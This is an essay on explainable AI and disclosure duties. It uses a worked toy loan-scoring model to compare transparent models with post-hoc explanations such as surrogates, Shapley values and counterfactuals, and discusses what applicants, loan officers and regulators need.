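# Explainable AI and the duty to explain: what explanations are for, and whether they make people more critical of AI outputs

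## The people involved and what might be disclosed to them

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research into ways to help people understand what machine-learning systems produce and why. There is also a partly moral, partly legal demand that people get an explanation if such a system affects them or if they have to act on its output. When a bank turns down a loan, hospital software marks a scan as suspicious, or a chatbot answers a question about a rash, somebody can reasonably ask what the result is based on. The European Union's 2016 data protection law contains provisions that many people describe as a "right to explanation", but according to *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), scholars dispute how far that right goes and whether anyone can enforce it.

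### A model and a refused loan

A machine-learning model is a rule for turning inputs into a result. A computer derives the rule by fitting it to past cases, instead of a programmer writing it out. To build a model for lending, a bank's staff gather records of old loans, note which borrowers repaid, choose a general form for the rule and run an optimisation procedure. The procedure adjusts the numbers inside the rule, called weights, until the results match the recorded outcomes about as well as that form allows. Staff can then enter a new applicant's details and get a score. A model's output is whatever it returns for one case, such as a score, a label, a recommendation or a passage of text.

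Models in commercial use are large. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey that 118 firms answered, found that gradient boosting was the most common type, at 32% of all reported uses. A gradient-boosting model adds up the results of many small decision trees (chains of yes-or-no questions about the inputs), and training fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. Anyone can read a single tree, but hundreds of them added together are hard to follow.

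A much smaller model will do for an example. Imagine a lender that looks at two facts about each applicant. L is 1 if the applicant has a low income and 0 otherwise; M is 1 if the applicant recently missed a payment and 0 otherwise. The score is

score = 0.80 − 0.20L − 0.10M − 0.15LM

and the lender refuses every application that scores under 0.50. The last term is the only odd one. LM is L multiplied by M, so it equals 1 only when both facts hold, and the model then takes off a further 0.15 from someone who has both problems at once. One applicant has a low income and a recent missed payment. For her L = M = 1, the score comes to 0.35, and the lender refuses the loan.

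A real lender would use more than two yes-or-no facts, but this toy model's whole rule is visible, so a reader can check any explanation of the refusal against what the model computes.

### Why an output can be opaque

An output is opaque to a person who cannot tell how or why the system produced it from the inputs. Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the Machine "Thinks"* distinguished three sources of opacity, which writers on the subject still use as a starting point: secrecy, the reader's lack of technical knowledge, and complexity that even experts cannot follow.

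Secrecy is the simplest form of opacity. The lender's staff could print the formula on the refusal letter but choose not to. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) calls this "shallow opacity" because it lasts only as long as the party in power wants it to. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) examine the two usual excuses for it. One is that applicants would "game" the system. They argue that this is a serious danger only if four conditions are all met: the model relies on rough stand-ins for what the lender really wants to know, applicants can change those stand-ins, they can do so with little effort or expense, and the change raises their score without making them better borrowers. An applicant who learns that missed payments count and starts paying on time is not gaming the system, because they have become a better borrower. The other excuse is trade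 secrecy, which Cofone and Strandburg accept to some extent where a commercial developer still has to earn back an investment, but not where a public body designed the system itself.

If the lender published its formula, many applicants still would not understand it. Reading code or mathematics is a specialist skill, and a person who has never met a product term will not see how LM affects her. Burrell called this technical illiteracy. These applicants need a translator or a plainer account, and publishing more material of the same kind would not help them.

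Systems that are opaque because they are complex are the hard case. *Data over dialogue* (2025) calls the problem a "cognitive mismatch", because training optimises over a great many variables at once, while people reason in a few steps that each mean something to them. The programmer of such a system does not really know which patterns in the data it has picked up. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that opacity depends on the person as well as the system, and that even someone who understands perfectly well how a network functions may be unable to examine one, because it has too many connections and weights to go through.

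Firms that use these models report the same difficulty. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) describes meetings in late 2025 where several participants from regulated firms thought that the traditional way of checking a model, by understanding how its inputs map to its outputs, was no longer tenable for increasingly complex AI. They wanted more weight on testing, monitoring and guardrails around outcomes. These views deserve some caution because the firms were telling their own regulator what it should expect of them, and the meeting rules kept the speakers anonymous. The comments were also mainly about generative systems, and a credit score based on a few dozen variables is much easier to understand.

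Secrecy also gets blamed on complexity. In the 2024 survey, 34% of firms claimed to understand the AI technologies they used completely, while 46% said they understood them only partly, mainly because they had bought models from other companies. So a lender can itself lack information about the model it uses. Cofone and Strandburg argue that organisations choose how complex their models are, and that even when nobody can follow a model, an organisation could still disclose what it trained the model to predict, on which data, and how often the model is wrong.

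*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) extends Burrell's list to six types of opacity, for the use of governments that oversee AI. The additions include strategic behaviour by the system under oversight and companies that in effect regulate themselves, which concern a regulator more than a loan applicant. The original three are enough here, and they matter because they call for different remedies. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) sensibly separates secrecy from illiteracy and complexity. Building explanations into a system can help with the latter two, but secrecy is the owner's decision, and no explanation method will overturn it.

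The loan formula is simple, so if the applicant doesn't understand something about it, either the lender has withheld that information or nobody has taught her to read the formula.

### Decision subject, user and deployer

The applicant is the decision subject, the person about whom a decision is made with the help of an output. The loan officer who sees 0.35 on a screen and has to act on it is the user. The lender is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system and usually owes any disclosure. The model often comes from a separate developer, so many deployers can pass on only what their supplier has told them. Third-party systems made up a third of reported uses in the 2024 survey and 39% in the 2026 survey, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's digest of the results; among the systems that firms rated most important,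 the share was 53%. The size of the rise is uncertain because, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions changed between the two surveys.

In finance, at least, AI systems still seem to have human users, despite how much firms automate. In the 2024 survey, 55% of uses involved some automation, but only 2% involved fully autonomous decision-making. In 2026, most of the AI agents that firms had deployed (systems that carry out sequences of steps on their own) recommended actions to people who made the final decision, and firms were reluctant to let agents approve customer outcomes. The 2024 percentages count kinds of use, though, so they give little indication of how many people are affected. A scoring model that refuses a million applicants without human review counts once, as does a tool that drafts memos.

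The decision subject and the user want different things from an explanation. A loan applicant usually encounters the system only after it has been used, and she wants to understand why the lender refused her and to contest the refusal if it rests on a mistake. If the credit bureau wrongly recorded a missed payment, she can challenge the record only once she learns that it counted. The submissions discussed in *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) treat lack of information as a central obstacle, because people who cannot work out why a decision went against them cannot meaningfully contest it. The paper also acknowledges that human decision-makers are often opaque.

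The officer is involved earlier, before the decision is made, and has to judge whether to follow this output. He may know something the model doesn't take into account, for instance that the applicant's income is low only because she has just returned from parental leave. A sign that the score is unreliable for people like her would help him. A letter that gives income and the missed payment as the reasons could serve the applicant very well without giving the officer any such sign, because a bad model's scores are also based on factors that can be listed in a letter.

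Sometimes one person has both roles. Someone who asks a chatbot about her own symptoms reads the output, acts on it and is affected by the result.

### The four blanks in a disclosure duty

A disclosure duty is a moral or legal obligation to give someone information about a system or a decision. Defining such a duty requires specifying who owes the information, to whom, what it consists of, and what it is for. People who argue over "transparency" or "the right to an explanation" have often assumed different answers to these questions without noticing.

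Disclosure rules are much older than machine learning. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) examines policies under which a government makes companies publish particular facts to bring about a particular result. Its opening example is the 2010 American rule that requires restaurants to post calories on menus. The restaurant owes the diner a calorie count, and the purpose is to reduce obesity. The paper finds that such a rule works only if people see the information, understand it and let it change what they choose, and companies then notice the changed choices and respond as lawmakers hoped. Many policies fail at one of these steps, and incomplete or outdated information can leave people worse off than before.

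The cycle applies only in part to a refused applicant, because she is not choosing from a menu, but it still suggests what to check. If the lender owes her reasons so that she can contest the refusal, she has to receive them, understand them and have somewhere to send an objection, and somebody at the lender has to have the authority to change the result. If the purpose is to help the officer catch wrong scores, the officer has to read the explanation, be able to use it to tell wrong scores from right ones, and be allowed to overrule the model. If a duty to explain has no stated purpose, nobody can show that it has failed, which is a reason to distrust it.

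Cofone and Strandburg also count the general public and competitors among the possible recipients of disclosures. The public can use them to hold organisations to account, while competitors may copy a system or improve on it. Where full publication would do harm, Cofone and Strandburg would send the details to independent auditors, an expert agency or a court under a confidentiality order. They also want disclosure in stages, in which every organisation publishes a modest set of facts and those whose first figures look bad must disclose more.

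### What the lender could disclose

For the refused loan there are at least five things that the lender might disclose.

| Disclosure | What it might contain here | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
| That a model was used | A computer model scored the application | The system |
| The error rate | How often the lender refuses people who would have repaid, and approves people who do not | The system |
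| The formula | The equation above and the cut-off of 0.50 | The system |
| Reasons for this refusal | Low income and a recent missed payment lowered the score | This applicant |
| What would have changed it | Without the missed payment, or with a higher income, the application would have passed | This applicant |

The last column affects when the lender can disclose something. The lender can describe the system to people before they apply, but can explain a particular refusal only after making it.

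With a formula this short, the applicant, or someone helping her, could work out the last two rows, so the formula is the fullest disclosure of her own case. The list therefore does not run from least to most open. If the model were made of hundreds of decision trees, she could not do this, and someone would have to produce the reasons by a separate method, which might get them wrong. In neither case could she work out the error rate from the model alone, because it depends on what borrowers went on to do.

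Error rates are also the disclosure that lenders have the least reason to object to. Cofone and Strandburg would make organisations publish them for every important decision system, broken down by social group, because, they argue, these figures don't help applicants game the system or competitors copy it. They acknowledge that the true outcome is sometimes unavailable. A lender, for example, never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. They reply that it can still publish estimates, with the method behind them, and the share of each group that it refuses, which it can count directly. In their view, an organisation that cannot produce any such figures has already failed the minimum standard.

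The refused loan raises the question of what an explanation would have to do for the applicant, who wants to understand or contest the score of 0.35, and for the officer, who must decide whether to follow it. It also raises the question of whether an explanation makes people more critical of AI outputs. An officer who sees "low income, missed payment" printed next to the score might check the file, or he might think the reasons make the score look well founded and sign the refusal.

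## Transparent models and explanations added afterwards

A lender writing a refusal letter can use a model simple enough for staff to read the reasons directly from it, or it can use any model and run a separate method on it afterwards to get the reasons. Lipton (2016) separated these ideas in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, after finding that machine-learning papers regularly called their models interpretable without saying what they meant. A transparent model is one whose workings a person can follow, so it needs no separate explanation. A post-hoc explanation is an account of an output that the model itself or a separate method gives afterwards, without showing how the model works.

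### What makes a model transparent

Lipton found that people mean three things by transparency. A model has simulatability if a person can take the inputs and the weights and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. It has decomposability if every input, weight and calculation has a meaning that can be put into words. It has algorithmic transparency if people understand how training arrives at the weights and can, for instance, prove that training will settle on one answer.

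The loan formula has all three properties. An applicant can work out her score by hand. Each term has a plain meaning, including the joint penalty in the LM term. The training can also be understood. Suppose the lender recorded a 1 for every past borrower who repaid and a 0 for every one who didn't, and chose the weights that minimize the squared errors. The formula has four numbers and there are four kinds of borrower, so if the records include some of each kind, exactly one set of numbers is best, and it gives each kind a score equal to the share who repaid. A score of 0.35 would then mean that 35% of past borrowers with a low income and a recent missed payment repaid.

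People often treat linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results, as the standard example of interpretability. According to Lipton, the American credit-scoring company FICO gives interpretability as a reason for using logistic regression, which turns such a sum into a probability. But nobody can work through a linear model with 5,000 inputs in their head. A clerk who needed five seconds per input would spend about seven hours on one applicant. She could still look up any weight and say what it meant, and statisticians understand the fitting procedure well, so the model is still decomposable and algorithmically transparent, but it is not simulatable. Lipton concludes that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, and that a compact neural network can be more transparent than a very large model of any of these types.

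Decomposability also requires inputs that people can interpret, but modellers often get a linear model to perform well by feeding it elaborate combinations of the raw data. Even the weight on a simple input can mislead. In Lipton's example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity.

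*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats any simulatable model as also decomposable and algorithmically transparent, but that doesn't follow from Lipton's definitions. Someone can easily apply a rule that refuses everyone whose "variable 17" exceeds 0.3 without knowing what variable 17 is. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) uses "algorithmic transparency" in a different sense, to mean a clear procedure for getting from input to output, such as finding the most similar past case and giving the new one the same label. A claim that a model is transparent therefore means little unless the person making it specifies a definition, as Lipton asked.

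One output can be easy to follow even when the whole model is not. A decision tree with a million endings may need only twenty yes-or-no questions to reach any of them. A loan applicant could check her own twenty answers in a minute, but the lender's staff would still not know how the tree treats everyone else. An explanation of one output is called local, and an explanation of the model's behaviour across all cases is called global.

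### Explaining the loan model with its formula hidden

Suppose the lender bought the model and has never seen the formula. Its staff can still enter applicants' details and read off the scores, and two yes-or-no inputs have only four possible combinations.

| Low income (L) | Recent missed payment (M) | Score | Score from a simpler copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.8375 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.5625 |
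| 0 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.6625 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.3875 |

The simpler copy, which researchers call a surrogate model, is a global post-hoc explanation. An analyst who doesn't know about the product term fits one weight per input to the four scores, and the best fit is 0.8375 − 0.275L − 0.175M. This formula is off by 0.0375 for every applicant, but it gives the same loan decisions as the real model.

Feature attribution is usually local, meaning that it gives each input a share of the credit or blame for one output. The best-known method is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. It needs a baseline, and an obvious choice here is an applicant with neither problem, who scores 0.80. The refused applicant scores 0.35, which leaves a drop of 0.45 to divide up.

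One could turn the baseline applicant into the refused one, a single input at a time, and record how far the score falls at each step. The trouble is that the result depends on the order. If low income comes first, it costs 0.20 and the missed payment then costs 0.25. If the missed payment comes first, it costs 0.10 and low income then costs 0.35. The Shapley value is the average over both orders. If s(L, M) stands for the score, then

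share of low income = ½[s(1,0) − s(0,0)] + ½[s(1,1) − s(0,1)] = ½(−0.20) + ½(−0.35) = −0.275

share of the missed payment = ½[s(0,1) − s(0,0)] + ½[s(1,1) − s(1,0)] = ½(−0.10) + ½(−0.25) = −0.175

and the two shares add up to the whole drop of 0.45. Anyone who could see the formula would recognise each input's own penalty plus half of the joint penalty of 0.15. With twenty inputs there are more than a million combinations to score, so software for larger models takes samples or uses shortcuts.

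The explanation depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Suppose the analyst compares the refused applicant with someone who also missed a payment but has a good income. The entire drop from 0.70 to 0.35 is then attributed to low income, because both people missed a payment.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the output. Without the missed payment the applicant would have scored 0.60, and with a higher income she would have scored 0.70. The cut-off is 0.50, so either change alone would have been enough for her to get the loan.

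An attribution divides up the difference between two people's scores, whereas a counterfactual describes what would happen to one person's score after a change. The missed payment's share is −0.175, but clearing it would raise the score by 0.25, to 0.60, because the joint penalty disappears as soon as either problem does. An applicant who read the share as a counterfactual would expect a score of only 0.525. That mistake is harmless with a cut-off of 0.50, but with a cut-off of 0.55 the applicant would wrongly conclude that clearing the missed payment was not enough. Counterfactuals are also incomplete, because an applicant who learns only that either change would have been enough can't tell that income counted for more.

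A lender that offers a single counterfactual chooses it for the applicant. Rudin (2018) points out in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that the most useful counterfactual is the change the applicant would find easiest, and the lender doesn't know whether she could more easily cut her debts or find a better-paid job. She may not know this herself until she tries.

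Heat maps do for pictures roughly what attribution does for a loan file. In a common version, the software calculates how steeply the output would change if each pixel changed very slightly, and colours the pixels with the steepest slopes most strongly. If L and M could vary smoothly, the same calculation on the refused applicant would give slopes of −0.35 for low income and −0.25 for the missed payment. These add up to more than the whole drop, because a slope describes only the effect of very small changes to one case. Lipton warns that changing a single pixel may make the map look very different. Rudin objects that a heat map shows which part of the picture matters but not what the network does with it. In her example, the maps supporting the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" for the same photograph look essentially the same.

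An explanation by example shows the new case beside the past cases that the model treats as most similar. The software might show a loan officer twenty past borrowers with a low income and a recent missed payment, seven of whom repaid. These examples don't show how much weight the model gave each factor. But if the officer knows that the applicant has just returned from parental leave, he can check whether any of the seven had a similar history, which he could not do with a list of weights.

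A language model can also write an explanation in prose. Lipton describes an early system in which one model chose the moves in a game and another learned to describe the strategy from human players' explanations. He noted that the descriptions might sound plausible without matching what the first model did. A language model that received only the loan file and the refusal could write that the lender declined the application because of low income and a missed payment, even if the scoring model had ignored income.

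### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin thinks organisations should use transparent models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. If an explanation matched a black box perfectly, it would be the same function, and the black box would be unnecessary. Any separate explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, as the simpler copy of the loan model is. A transparent model is its own explanation, so the explanation can't differ from what the model computes. If the transparent model is also just as accurate, its only drawback is the work of building it, and Rudin thinks an analyst's time costs much less than a flawed model in a court or a hospital.

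Many of Rudin's examples concern COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. The score doesn't account for the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to consider that separately, and Rudin suspects that many don't know this. It also requires more than 130 items of information about each person. If each item has an independent 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error. She compares COMPAS with a three-rule model that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, the model's error rates were similar to those of COMPAS.

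This comparison is weak evidence on whether complicated machine learning beats simple rules because, by Rudin's own account, experts designed COMPAS by hand and it would probably count as interpretable if its owner published it. The example does support her point that secrecy can protect a product with no advantage in accuracy. Her credit example is more relevant to machine learning. In 2018 FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. Rudin was part of a team that entered a transparent model instead and won a prize, and she reports that it performed no worse than the black boxes.

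Rudin thinks such results occur because a finite dataset rarely singles out one best model. Many different models fit the data about equally well. She calls these models a Rashomon set, and if the set is large, it probably includes a simple model. She presents this as a theory that still needs testing.

She also proposes two rules for lawmakers. The stronger would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when a transparent model performs equally well. The weaker would only require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate the transparent alternatives are.

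### How much accuracy a transparent model costs

Rudin's claim about accuracy is narrower than often assumed. She makes it for structured data with meaningful features, which in practice means tables such as loan files, and more tentatively for images.

Most of the recent tests on data in tables involve additive models, which give each input its own curve and add up the values, sometimes with extra terms for pairs of inputs. The loan formula is a tiny additive model, and the explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a widely used one. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 kinds of model on 51 datasets. On average, the error of the best method on each dataset was 7.8% lower than that of CatBoost, a gradient-boosting program, 15.0% lower than that of the EBM and 31.4% lower than that of a linear model, after tuning all three. For yes-or-no outcomes, the error is the share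 of pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order. If an EBM misordered 20 of every 100 pairs of good and bad borrowers, a 15% cut would reduce that to 17. The benchmark's ratings imply that CatBoost would beat the EBM on about four datasets in five.

Transparent models therefore predict less well on average, though the gap is modest for a good additive model and much larger for a plain linear one. Other comparisons mostly agree. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven additive models with seven common machine-learning models on twenty datasets and found "no strict trade-off", which is a weaker finding than no loss of performance. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 papers with 430 datasets and found that neither type of model consistently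 performed better. The networks tended to do better with more data and more inputs, although their lead shrank over the years. The review left out boosted trees, the type of model that British financial firms reported using most.

Two papers report better results for transparent models, but in both the researchers were testing a model of their own. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, place their additive model in the top third of about thirty competitors and claim that it beats a leading boosted-tree program when new data differ from the training data. That advantage would matter to a lender, because borrowers change with the economy. TabArena leaves out such shifts. *XNNTab* (2025) describes an interpretable neural network that matched black-box models on some datasets and fell slightly short on others. Rudin warns that researchers tend to tune their own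 method harder than its rivals, and her warning also applies to results that favour transparent models.

She would also object to these benchmarks because they hold the data fixed, whereas in practice an analyst who can read a model finds mistakes in the data, corrects them and fits the model again. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the larger gains came from reprocessing the data after interpreting the results. Erickson and colleagues acknowledge that better preparation of the inputs could change their ranking. Better preparation could also help the black boxes, so this is more a reason to doubt the size of the gap than evidence that there is none.

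### What the transparent models are like

Transparent models differ in the kind of transparency they offer. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and labelled each method with one of Lipton's senses. The EBM performed best and was classed as decomposable. An EBM with fifty inputs has at least fifty curves, too many for a person to work through in their head. When the task was to predict a quantity, symbolic regression came close to the EBM, and it searches for a short mathematical formula that a person can work through. When the task was to sort cases into two classes, as in lending, the EBM kept a slight lead and most of the other methods were hard to tell apart. The study didn't include black boxes, but it suggests that a lender that has settled on a transparent model may lose little by choosing one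 that its applicants could follow.

*How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) reports that different ways of training additive models can produce equally accurate models that contradict each other. It also reports that models that use only a few inputs can miss patterns and treat small groups unfairly. Rudin regards the abundance of good models as an advantage, since an expert can pick the one that makes most sense. But although the reasons in the refused applicant's letter would be faithful to the lender's model, she might have received different reasons, or even a loan, if the analyst had chosen another equally accurate model.

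Others doubt that transparent models are as explainable as Rudin assumes. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025), a review, reports a study of public-policy applications that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, but also found that interpretable models were not inherently more explainable. Lipton had already cautioned that giving up predictive power to win doctors' trust might work against the longer-term aim of improving health care.

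For credit, the evidence makes Rudin's weaker rule more practical than her stronger one. Under the stronger rule, a firm could keep its black box by showing any gain in accuracy, and TabArena's figures suggest it could often show a small one. Lawmakers would have to decide how small a gain is too small to count. Under the weaker rule, firms would have to publish the accuracy of the best transparent model they had tried, so a regulator could at least see how much accuracy, if any, the black box added in each case.

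There are fewer transparent models for data that isn't in tables. Rudin describes a network that classifies a photograph of a bird by comparing parts of it with typical parts from the training pictures, such as a sparrow's head or throat. She says it is about as accurate as the ordinary networks it is based on. But someone who asks a chatbot about a rash has no transparent model of comparable ability to switch to, so any explanation she gets will be post-hoc.

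## What different people need an explanation to do

People who ask for an explanation of an output usually want something beyond the explanation. A refused loan applicant wants the loan or a fair hearing, and the loan officer wants to avoid signing a bad refusal. *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021) describes how an explanation could help them. A method such as feature attribution gives people information that helps them understand the system or one of its outputs. That understanding can then help them, for example, contest a decision, find a bug or trust the system to the right degree. Circumstances such as the time available and how much is at stake affect how well this works.

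They collected 29 such interests from more than 100 publications, most of which claimed that explanations served them without testing it. More publications covered trust than any other interest, but only eleven of these reported a test. Two found that explanations helped, three had mixed results and six were inconclusive.

### Where the chain can break

The information can be wrong, because a post-hoc method may not match the model. Even accurate information may not produce understanding. Technical details that help an expert developer can hinder a novice, and someone who is rushed or overworked will get less out of the same explanation. People also sometimes think they understand a system when they don't. Langer and colleagues describe tests that avoid this problem by making people use what they have learned, for example to predict the output for a person with a given profile. Speith, Crook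 and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, propose thinking of understanding in terms of such abilities. An applicant who mistook the missed payment's Shapley share for the effect of clearing it would predict the wrong score and fail such a test, even if the letter had seemed clear to her.

Understanding a system may also fail to serve a stakeholder's interest. Langer and colleagues distinguish between knowing whether a system is fair and the system being fair. An explanation can show that a model is unfair, but the model stays unfair until somebody changes it. Sometimes understanding works against an interest. A person who learns where a system tends to fail may trust it less, which helps her but hurts the seller. Langer and colleagues cite an experiment on automated personnel selection in which extra information made the system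 seem more transparent to participants but also made them less willing to accept it.

In their model, an explanation can serve people's interests only by helping them understand, which seems too strict. An applicant who reads that she would have passed without the missed payment can clear it, apply again and get the loan with hardly any idea how the lender reached the score. An explanation can also affect people who have understood nothing, as when an officer feels reassured simply because reasons appear next to the score.

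### Five people ask about one refusal

Langer and colleagues sort the people with an interest in a system into five classes. Each would ask something different about the refused loan.

| Who | Question about the refusal | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision subject | Why did you refuse me, and are your facts about me right? | The inputs the lender used, and the changes that would have been enough |
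| User | Should I follow the 0.35 for this applicant? | Similar past cases, and how often the model is wrong about them |
| Deployer | Are refusals like this one lawful, and will our staff work with the system? | An account of the whole model, with error rates for each social group |
| Developer | Is the extra penalty for having both problems a real pattern? | The formula and the past records behind each term |
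| Regulator | Does the lender treat people lawfully, and who answers for a mistake? | Test results, and a record of who chose and approved what |

Langer and colleagues count fairness among the main interests of decision subjects, but an explanation of one person's case does little to serve that interest. It may help a loan applicant spot a wrong entry in her record, but she can't learn from it whether the lender refuses women more often than equally reliable men, which requires comparing many applicants. To complain of discrimination, she needs the figures that a regulator would ask for.

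The officer needs to know when to distrust the score. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, discusses several critics who doubt that explanations are necessary for this. One of them, Robbins, argues that an explanation helps the officer only if he already knows which reasons are good ones, and that if he knows that, the lender could write those reasons into an ordinary program and do without machine learning. Buijsman replies that people can often judge a reason without being able to write down a rule. Most of us can tell that someone drives badly, but few could fully describe how to drive. This seems right about the officer, who can see without a formula that parental leave makes a low income less worrying. But an officer who knew nothing about lending would have no way to judge the reasons.

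An alternative would be software that flags unusual applicants, for whom models tend to perform worse. Buijsman objects that such software can't distinguish the unusual cases the model handled sensibly from those it got badly wrong. He suspects it is partly an empirical question whether people spot more mistakes when they see a model's reasons.

The developer will be most interested in the term that subtracts a further 0.15. Suppose that only twenty past borrowers had both problems and seven of them repaid. The score of 0.35 would match the records exactly, but with so few cases the true repayment rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to nearly 60%, so it might be above the cut-off. A list of reasons for this one refusal would not show how uncertain the score is.

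Deployers want their staff to accept the system, and according to Langer and colleagues their worst case is that users reject one that works. The loan officer also needs to be able to reject a wrong score. If the lender chose its explanations by how willingly officers followed the scores, it could get the acceptance it wanted but leave him worse at his job.

Ordish, Brigden and Hall (2020), in *Black Box Medicine and Transparency*, made a similar list for medical software. They think one explanation is unlikely to satisfy everyone, because what a regulator needs to test a device for safety may be very different from what a patient wants to know about her care.

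### What makes an explanation good

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) collects findings on explanation from philosophy and psychology for AI researchers. Miller reports that explanations are contrastive, meaning that someone who asks why P happened wants to know why it happened rather than some alternative Q, which he calls the foil. People rarely expect the complete cause of an event, so the explainer selects a few causes, often in a biased way, and adapts the account to what they think the listener already believes. Miller also found that statistical generalisations don't satisfy people unless they come with a causal explanation of the generalisation.

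Ordish and colleagues retell an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton, who asked his three-year-old son why he had thrown his food on the floor. The boy answered that he was full. This explained why he hadn't eaten the food, but his father wanted to know why he hadn't left it on the plate.

The applicant's refusal also has more than one foil. If she compares herself with a friend who has a good income but missed a payment too, her income explains the refusal. If her friend has a low income but paid on time, the missed payment explains it. The baseline of a feature attribution is also a kind of foil, and if the lender's foil isn't the one the applicant had in mind, the explanation may not answer her question.

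Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, consider contrast an advantage because a person can answer a contrastive question completely by knowing what differs between two cases, without knowing every cause. Counterfactuals seem well suited to such questions, since they answer the ones that *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) labels "Why Not" and "How to be That". They suit yes-or-no decisions best. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) points out that a doctor who asks why the software recommended one treatment rather than another wants to know how the two differ, whereas a counterfactual gives a change in the patient's data that would have led to a different recommendation.

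*Semantics and explanation* (2020) deals with the harder case of deep neural networks, where a search for a small change that flips the output can turn up an adversarial example, an input altered so slightly that a person would see no relevant difference. "We would not have marked your scan as suspicious if these forty pixels had been slightly darker" may be true, brief and contrastive but still useless to the patient and her doctor. A good explanation therefore has to cite a difference that means something to the person asking.

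Buijsman takes a further requirement from the philosopher James Woodward. An explanation of why a variable Y has a certain value must give the value of another variable X and a general rule that correctly predicts how Y would change if someone changed X. The rule must be right about at least one such change, and the more changes it covers, the better. The lender's formula covers all of them, while a single counterfactual covers only one and gives no rule for the others. An applicant who learns what would have happened without the missed payment still doesn't know what effect a higher income would have had.

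Explanatory pragmatists hold that the quality of an explanation depends on who is asking and why. Páez argues in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that the purpose of explaining a model is to make it understandable to the people with a stake in it, so researchers need an account of what understanding is to have a well-defined goal. Ordish and colleagues take no position on pragmatism as a general theory, but they judge explanations of medical software by their purpose. They use the philosopher Achinstein's distinction between a correct explanation, which is true, and a good one, which also suits the interests, beliefs and abilities of its audience.

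If the lender sent the applicant every split in hundreds of decision trees, she would have a correct explanation that she couldn't use. Pragmatists can easily say what is wrong with that explanation, but they have more difficulty with people who want the wrong thing from one. An officer at the end of his shift may only want a reason to sign, and a plausible falsehood would give him one. So truth has to remain a separate condition, as it does for Achinstein, and somebody has to decide whose purposes count.

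But if explanations must be true, Rudin's objection returns, since she holds that any separate explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, replies that science has not traditionally demanded strict truth. Physicists ignore friction or treat planets as points, and philosophers call these deliberate distortions idealisations. On this view, a simplified copy of a model can give people an adequate understanding of it without matching it everywhere. Sullivan still wants to separate idealisations from deceptive explanations. In earlier work she argued that an idealisation's false parts only make it more convenient, and that the understanding comes from its true parts.

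The simpler copy of the loan model leaves out the joint penalty, so it deducts the same 0.175 for anyone's missed payment. The real model deducts 0.10 if the applicant has a good income and 0.25 if the applicant has a low one. This difference matters little to a refused applicant, because the copy makes the same loan decisions as the real model. But a regulator who used the copy to check whether the lender penalizes low-income borrowers more for a missed payment would get the wrong answer. A lender that gives out a simplified copy should therefore say which questions it can't answer.

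### Explaining a refusal and justifying it

An explanation gives the main factors that led to a decision, while a justification gives grounds for thinking the decision right. In *Lost in Translation*, Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren (2023) find that legal reasons usually contain one or both, and argue that current explanation methods supply neither in the legal sense. They quote the legal scholars Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas, who wrote in 2018 that most discussion of machine learning had treated opening the black box and explaining what is inside as the proper task. A lender could explain its model in this way without addressing an applicant's complaint.

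Suppose the lender finds that people who apply between midnight and four in the morning repay less often, and it subtracts 0.20 from their scores. It publishes the new formula, so an applicant who would otherwise have scored 0.60 can see exactly why she got 0.40. The rule is public and simple, but she may still find it senseless, because nobody can tell her why the hour should matter, and unfair, because she works nights. If the lender replies that the pattern in its data is real, it gives her the kind of statistical answer that Miller found unsatisfying.

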